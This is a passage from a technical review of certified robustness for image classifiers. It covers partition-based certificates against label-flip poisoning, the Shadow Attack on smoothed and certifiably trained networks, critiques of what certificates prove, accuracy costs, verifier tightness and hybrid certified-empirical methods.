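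The same calculation shows how very small partitions can help. With 1,000 voters, 1% of each voter's 50 labels is half a label, so the attacker has to flip one whole label for each of 501 voters. Real voters trained on 50 labels disagree much more often than this example assumes, which reduces the number of flips needed.

The experiments therefore do not show that heavy partitioning is a mistake. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's 1,000 voters have a median of 392 certified flips, compared with the 219 that Mohgaonkar and colleagues report for ten voters. Both groups used the same pre-trained image features. Levine and Feizi's median is the stricter measure because it counts misclassified images as failures, while the 219 covers only correctly classified images. On MNIST, the corresponding figures are 485 with 1,200 voters and 356 with twelve. Someone who only wants a large median guarantee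 would do better with the older black-box method, but would have to train many more models.

Black-box methods have also improved since then. *Run-Off Election* (2023) presents a different way of combining the votes that uses no white-box information. The method raised certified accuracy against data poisoning by up to 3–4% over two earlier partition methods, and by around 12–27% over the previous best results when combined with a boosted ensemble.

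### What the gain depends on

The largest measured gains are for networks of infinite width, so the previous section's reservations about finite networks also apply to these gains. The certified networks are also very simple. On MNIST, for example, they have a single convolutional layer, and the pre-trained feature network had already extracted most of the useful information from the images.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested SVM-type networks on CIFAR-10, both singly and in ensembles, and found evidence that strong regularisation leaves accuracy competitive. They did not repeat the test on MNIST because the method requires so little regularisation there. These experiments do not cover the regression networks with λ = 100 that produced the median of 219.

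Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried ensembles of finite networks, in which each voter was a single linear layer on top of the CIFAR-10 features. To certify how many flips each voter could tolerate, they ran the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues with one more flip each time until it could no longer certify the voter's prediction. That method does not distinguish between rival classes, so they used the same number for all of them. Certified accuracy was still substantially higher than with the black-box formula. But the repeated runs took so much computation that the test covered only small numbers of partitions, where even a loose white-box bound can easily beat a limit of k/2. In a separate comparison of single models, the interval method certified far fewer predictions than ScaLabelCert did for a similar network of infinite width.

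Nobody has measured a comparable gain for attacks that alter the training images. EnsembleCert could in principle handle them, since it requires only the number of examples an attacker must corrupt to change each voter's prediction, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues say finding these numbers efficiently is an open problem. Black-box certificates are also much smaller in this setting. If the attacker can insert or delete training examples, the voters can't rely on features learned from the whole training set, and Levine and Feizi's median certificate on CIFAR-10 is only 9 insertions or deletions, with 50 partitions and an ordinary accuracy of 70.16%.

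## What a certificate leaves unprotected and what it costs

Larger certificates are worth having only if a proof about a perturbation set makes a deployed system safer. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that it does in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, but they acknowledge that companies willingly deploy models vulnerable to adversarial examples and that few use certified defences. Critics object that attackers can use perturbations outside the set, that a certificate says little about an input someone may already have altered, and that certification reduces accuracy too much and requires too much computation.

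### Attacks from outside the perturbation set

An attacker has no reason to stay within the certified distance if a larger change would also go unnoticed. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack on this idea, which they call the Shadow Attack. For a wrong class c, it looks for the change δ that minimises

$$L_c(x + \delta) + \lambda_1\, C(\delta) + \lambda_2\, TV(\delta) + \lambda_3\, D(\delta).$$

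The loss L_c is low when the classifier strongly favours c. The other terms keep the change hard to notice. C grows with the average change in each colour channel, TV with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and D with the differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The resulting change is a smooth pattern of light and shade. It alters so many pixels that its ℓ2 length is large, but the image still looks natural.

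Ghiasi and colleagues attack randomized smoothing by averaging the loss over 400 noisy copies of an image, so that the base classifier also assigns the noisy copies to the wrong class and the smoothed classifier certifies that class. The attack found a misclassified version of every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered and attacked images.

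| Data | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images get larger radii on average. That is true in five of the seven rows, but on ImageNet with more noise the radii are almost 40% smaller. They tried only ten target classes there, so trying more might produce larger radii.

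They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 33% of attacked images were misclassified and certified, while only 28–29% of unaltered images were correctly classified and certified. For the 2/255 networks, the text gives the attack's success rate as roughly 15%, but the error rates in the results table imply 46–50%.

These attacks are consistent with the theorems. The certificate for an attacked image x′ correctly guarantees that every image within distance R of x′ gets the same label as x′, but the original image lies further away. If two inputs have different labels and certified radii R₁ and R₂, their certified regions cannot overlap, so the inputs are at least R₁ + R₂ apart. For the average radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this minimum distance is 1.12. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by six of its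 255 levels moves the image by 1.30. A change larger than R₁ + R₂ can therefore still be hard to see.

Mangal and colleagues reply that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement. Any realistic attacker can make tiny changes, so a model that fails on those is also unsafe against a wider range of attacks. This is reasonable, but it only shows that ℓp robustness is necessary. A model can have it and still fail against the Shadow Attack.

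Adversarial training also assumes a perturbation set, so the attack is not a reason to prefer empirical defences. When Ghiasi and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier trained with adversarial examples, the attacked images again had slightly larger certified radii than unaltered ones (0.65 compared with 0.60). The danger specific to certificates is that someone may trust a wrong answer because the system attached a large radius to it.

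### What a certificate proves about a received input

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They call their central objection "detection without distinction". A deployed system receives an input with no indication of whether anyone has altered it. A certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same label, but an incorrect label can have a certificate too. They conclude that a user cannot tell from a certificate whether an attack has taken place, and that the only reliable information the user can act on is the absence of a certificate.

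The linear classifier from the first section illustrates the problem. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂, and the input (1, 0.5) belongs to class A with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. An attacker moves it to (0.2, 1.3), where the score is −0.9. The system receives only this second point, labels it B and correctly certifies a radius of 0.3.

The certificate becomes informative once the attacker's budget has a known limit. If the certified radius exceeds that budget, the model would have given the unaltered input the same label, even if someone tampered with it. For example, if nobody can move an input by more than 0.2, the original must lie within 0.2 of the received point, so it was also in class B. Cullen and colleagues accept that a prediction cannot change under an attacker who stays within the certified bound. Their conclusion about the absence of a certificate therefore holds only for systems where the attacker's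 budget has no known limit.

Even with a bound, the model may be wrong about the unaltered input. Certified accuracy accounts for this only across a population of inputs. Mangal and colleagues distinguish three uses of the word "certified": training that minimises the worst-case loss, evaluation on a labelled test set, and a check on each input after deployment, with the model abstaining if the check fails. In an evaluation, the inputs are known to be unaltered and their labels are known, so there is no need to tell altered inputs from unaltered ones. If certified accuracy is 60% on a representative test set, an attacker within the budget cannot push accuracy on similar inputs much below 60%, but this does not show which future predictions are correct.

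A check after deployment needs larger radii than the usual evaluation suggests, because an attack can shrink the radius before the system runs the check. For Lipschitz certificates, and for smoothing apart from sampling error, moving the input by ε reduces the certified radius by at most ε. An input therefore needs an original radius of 2ε to be sure of passing a check at ε after an attack of the same size. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 46% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. A system that abstains below 0.5 can guarantee correct answers under attacks of that size for only 37% of inputs, and an attacker can force it to abstain on some of the rest.

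### Misread radii and missing criteria

Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a vote share of 0.75, so it certifies every input but is useless. This is a fair objection to reporting radii alone, but certified accuracy already counts wrong labels as failures. With ten equally common classes, this classifier would score 10%.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who learns that an input has a certified radius of 0.5 can skip perturbations smaller than that and search only larger ones. But the certificate creates no new adversarial examples, and an attacker with full access to the model can often compute the radius anyway. Seeing the certificate therefore only saves effort for attackers who can exceed the radius. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted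 access, which has little downside.

Another of their arguments concerns attackers who use a different norm from the certificate. They prove that an ℓp certificate of radius r, for inputs with d values, covers an ℓq attacker only up to

$$\min\left(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\, 1\right) r.$$

Converting an ℓ2 certificate into a guarantee against an ℓ∞ attacker shrinks the radius by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into a single input value. The conversion formula is correct and a developer can apply it in advance, so the danger is in quoting a radius without saying which attackers it covers.

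The complaint about missing criteria is better supported. A practitioner choosing a method needs comparable figures for running time, memory and how well the work divides among processors. Smoothing needs many evaluations but can run them in parallel with little memory, while methods that propagate bounds through the network need fewer passes but more memory. VNN-COMP compares bound-propagation tools under equal conditions but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. A radius is also hard to interpret on its own, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 2 might contain many other images from the same dataset or none.

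Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, so that certificates become security theatre. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that complacency could cancel the benefit. This is plausible, but they cite no study of how people respond to robustness certificates and draw instead on experience with privacy guarantees. So few certified systems are in use that there has been little opportunity to study how people respond to them.

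Besides rounding errors, software bugs can mislead users. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a published certifier that miscalculated Lipschitz constants for models with small weights. Anyone who could choose a model's initial weights could exploit the bug to get false certificates, even after robust training. Cullen and colleagues recommend shared, openly audited code like that developed by privacy researchers.

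### The cost in accuracy

The table compares CIFAR-10 results as percentages of test images. The ℓ∞ figures come from the experiments by Croce and Hein and by Mao and colleagues described earlier. The ℓ2 figures come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which certified every fifth test image.

| Perturbation set | Method | No attack | Under attack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
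|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.04 | – |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certified training (SABR) | 48.2 | – | 31.2 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 75.3 | – | 43.4 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Adaptive smoothing (ARS), σ = 0.25 | 84.1 | – | 51.4 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Hybrid (HyCAS), σ = 0.25 | 85.4 | – | 56.7 |

The ℓ∞ rows do not show the best current results. The adversarially trained network follows a 2017 method, so the table probably understates what empirical defences now achieve. SABR is also not the best certified method at this budget, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders. The ℓ2 rows have no matching figure for accuracy under attack because Dhar and colleagues ran their attacks in ℓ∞.

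At 8/255, the certified network is 39 points less accurate on unaltered images. Certified training accounts for only part of this gap, because the two networks have different designs. When Mao and colleagues trained the same small network both ways, the SABR version was about 21 points less accurate. The larger network and other differences explain the remaining 18 points.

Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy is not inevitable in theory. Suppose inputs from classes A and B are always at least 2ε apart. Half the difference between an input's distance to the nearest B and its distance to the nearest A is a score with Lipschitz constant 1. The score is at least ε for every A and at most −ε for every B, so a classifier that uses its sign is correct, with a certified radius of at least ε, for every input from either class. This proves that a suitable classifier exists, but a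 developer has to learn one from a limited number of examples, and current training methods lose accuracy in doing so.

### Weaker models and looser proofs

The two ℓ∞ networks are 12.8 points apart if we subtract certified accuracy from accuracy under attack. This figure is not the difference in their robustness. Let A₁ be the first network's accuracy under attack, C₂ the second network's certified accuracy, and R₁ and R₂ their true robust accuracies. Then

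$$A_1 - C_2 = (A_1 - R_1) + (R_1 - R_2) + (R_2 - C_2).$$

The first bracket counts adversarial examples that the attack missed, the second is the real difference between the models, and the third counts robust predictions that the verifier failed to prove. The first and third are never negative, so they can only make the empirical defence look better.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) shows how large the third bracket can be. It compares three verifiers on a network with one hidden layer at a budget of 0.1. Although the network was the same each time, linear relaxation certified 12.31% of inputs, a tighter relaxation based on second-order cones certified 52.31%, and semidefinite relaxation, the tightest of the three, certified 86.15%. The second-order cone method took 0.31 minutes per image and the semidefinite method took 329. A cascade that starts with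 a fast verifier and passes on the undecided inputs also certified 86.15%, in 168 minutes when it started with linear relaxation and 92 minutes when it started with second-order cones.

Attacking the certified network puts an upper limit on the third bracket, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack for this purpose. For SABR at 8/255, interval bounds are close to exact and Mao and colleagues used a strong verifier, so loose proofs probably explain little of the 12.8 points. Most of the gap then comes from the certified network being weaker and from adversarial examples that the attack missed on the other network. An adversarially trained network is hard to verify, so loose proofs could easily explain most of its gap.

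Smoothing also takes computing time. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test probabilistic methods on only 1% of the ImageNet validation set to save time. Newer methods may be faster. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method is 9 to 12 times faster than methods that use diffusion models as denoisers. On ImageNet, it reports higher certified accuracy than all the methods it compares against except those that use diffusion models.

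### Combining certified and empirical robustness

One approach is to use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certifiable one. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, minimise

$$(1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The first term measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original image. The second is the interval-bound loss from certified training, and α balances the two. The teacher is used only in training, so the student's certificates do not depend on the teacher being robust. Melis and colleagues found that copying the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than copying its internal features. *Learning Better Certified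 Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that its own teacher-based method improves results by about as much as the best earlier advances in training, but with noticeable extra computation during training or verification.

HyCAS, the hybrid by Dhar and colleagues, combines deterministic and probabilistic certificates. Its layers can stretch a change in the input only by a limited amount, and it adds random noise both to the input and inside the network. It can therefore compute both the usual smoothing radius and a second radius equal to a quarter of the gap between the top two scores. The second radius is a quarter of the gap because each score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the gap can change by at most 4.

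The published algorithm returns the larger radius and its label, but that radius is not a valid certificate for the combined system. Suppose smoothing gives class A with a radius of 0.5 and the score gap gives class B with a radius of 0.3, so the system returns A with a radius of 0.5. If an attacker moves the input by 0.2, the smoothing radius may fall to 0.3 while the other rises to 0.5, and the system then returns B. When the labels differ, the answer is safe in the worst case only up to half the difference between the radii, which is 0.1 here. When the labels agree, it is safe up to the average of the radii. Each certificate remains valid for its own classifier, and elsewhere in the paper Dhar and colleagues describe reporting the two separately.

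The reported gains also need independent confirmation. In the ImageNet comparison, the figures for ordinary smoothing closely match those published by Cohen and colleagues, but at half the radius. For instance, certified accuracy of about 37% at σ = 0.5 appears at radius 0.5 instead of 1.0, which makes ordinary smoothing look much weaker. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, ARS is reported to have non-zero certified accuracy at radius 1.5, but the formula that Dhar and colleagues say it uses cannot certify a radius above 0.95 with 100,000 samples.

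The paper provides little evidence that a single network has both kinds of robustness. Dhar and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise for the certified results and with adversarial examples for the results under attack. On a set of chest X-rays, accuracy without an attack was at most 81.6% in the certified experiments and 89.5% in the others, so these were apparently different networks. The adversarially trained network kept 86.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. However, the attack seems to have used one fixed draw of the network's internal noise, while the network predicted with a fresh one. An attack that averages over many draws, as is standard against randomised defences, might reduce this accuracy considerably.

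### Matching the set to the threat

Whether certificates are preferable therefore depends on how well the perturbation set covers what attackers can do. If it contains every manipulation available to them, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The safety benefit may then extend beyond the model. Mangal and colleagues cite formal analyses suggesting that, in machines that steer by camera, a more robust vision model can make the whole system provably safer.

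If attackers can also make changes outside the set the certificate covers, certified accuracy is not a lower bound on the system's accuracy against them. Obtaining the certificate still lowers accuracy and takes extra computation, and the defender has to rely on testing for the remaining attacks, as with an empirical defence. A certified network might withstand those attacks better than an uncertified one, but its certificate is not evidence that it will.

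Some limits on attackers are easier to justify than others. A developer who buys 50,000 labels from 100 suppliers, 500 from each, knows that one dishonest supplier can corrupt at most 500 of them, so a certificate against 500 label flips covers that supplier. Someone who submits an image, however, can change its pixels by more than 8/255. The limit for images is usually an assumption about which changes people would notice, and the Shadow Attack shows that people can overlook changes much larger than the limit.
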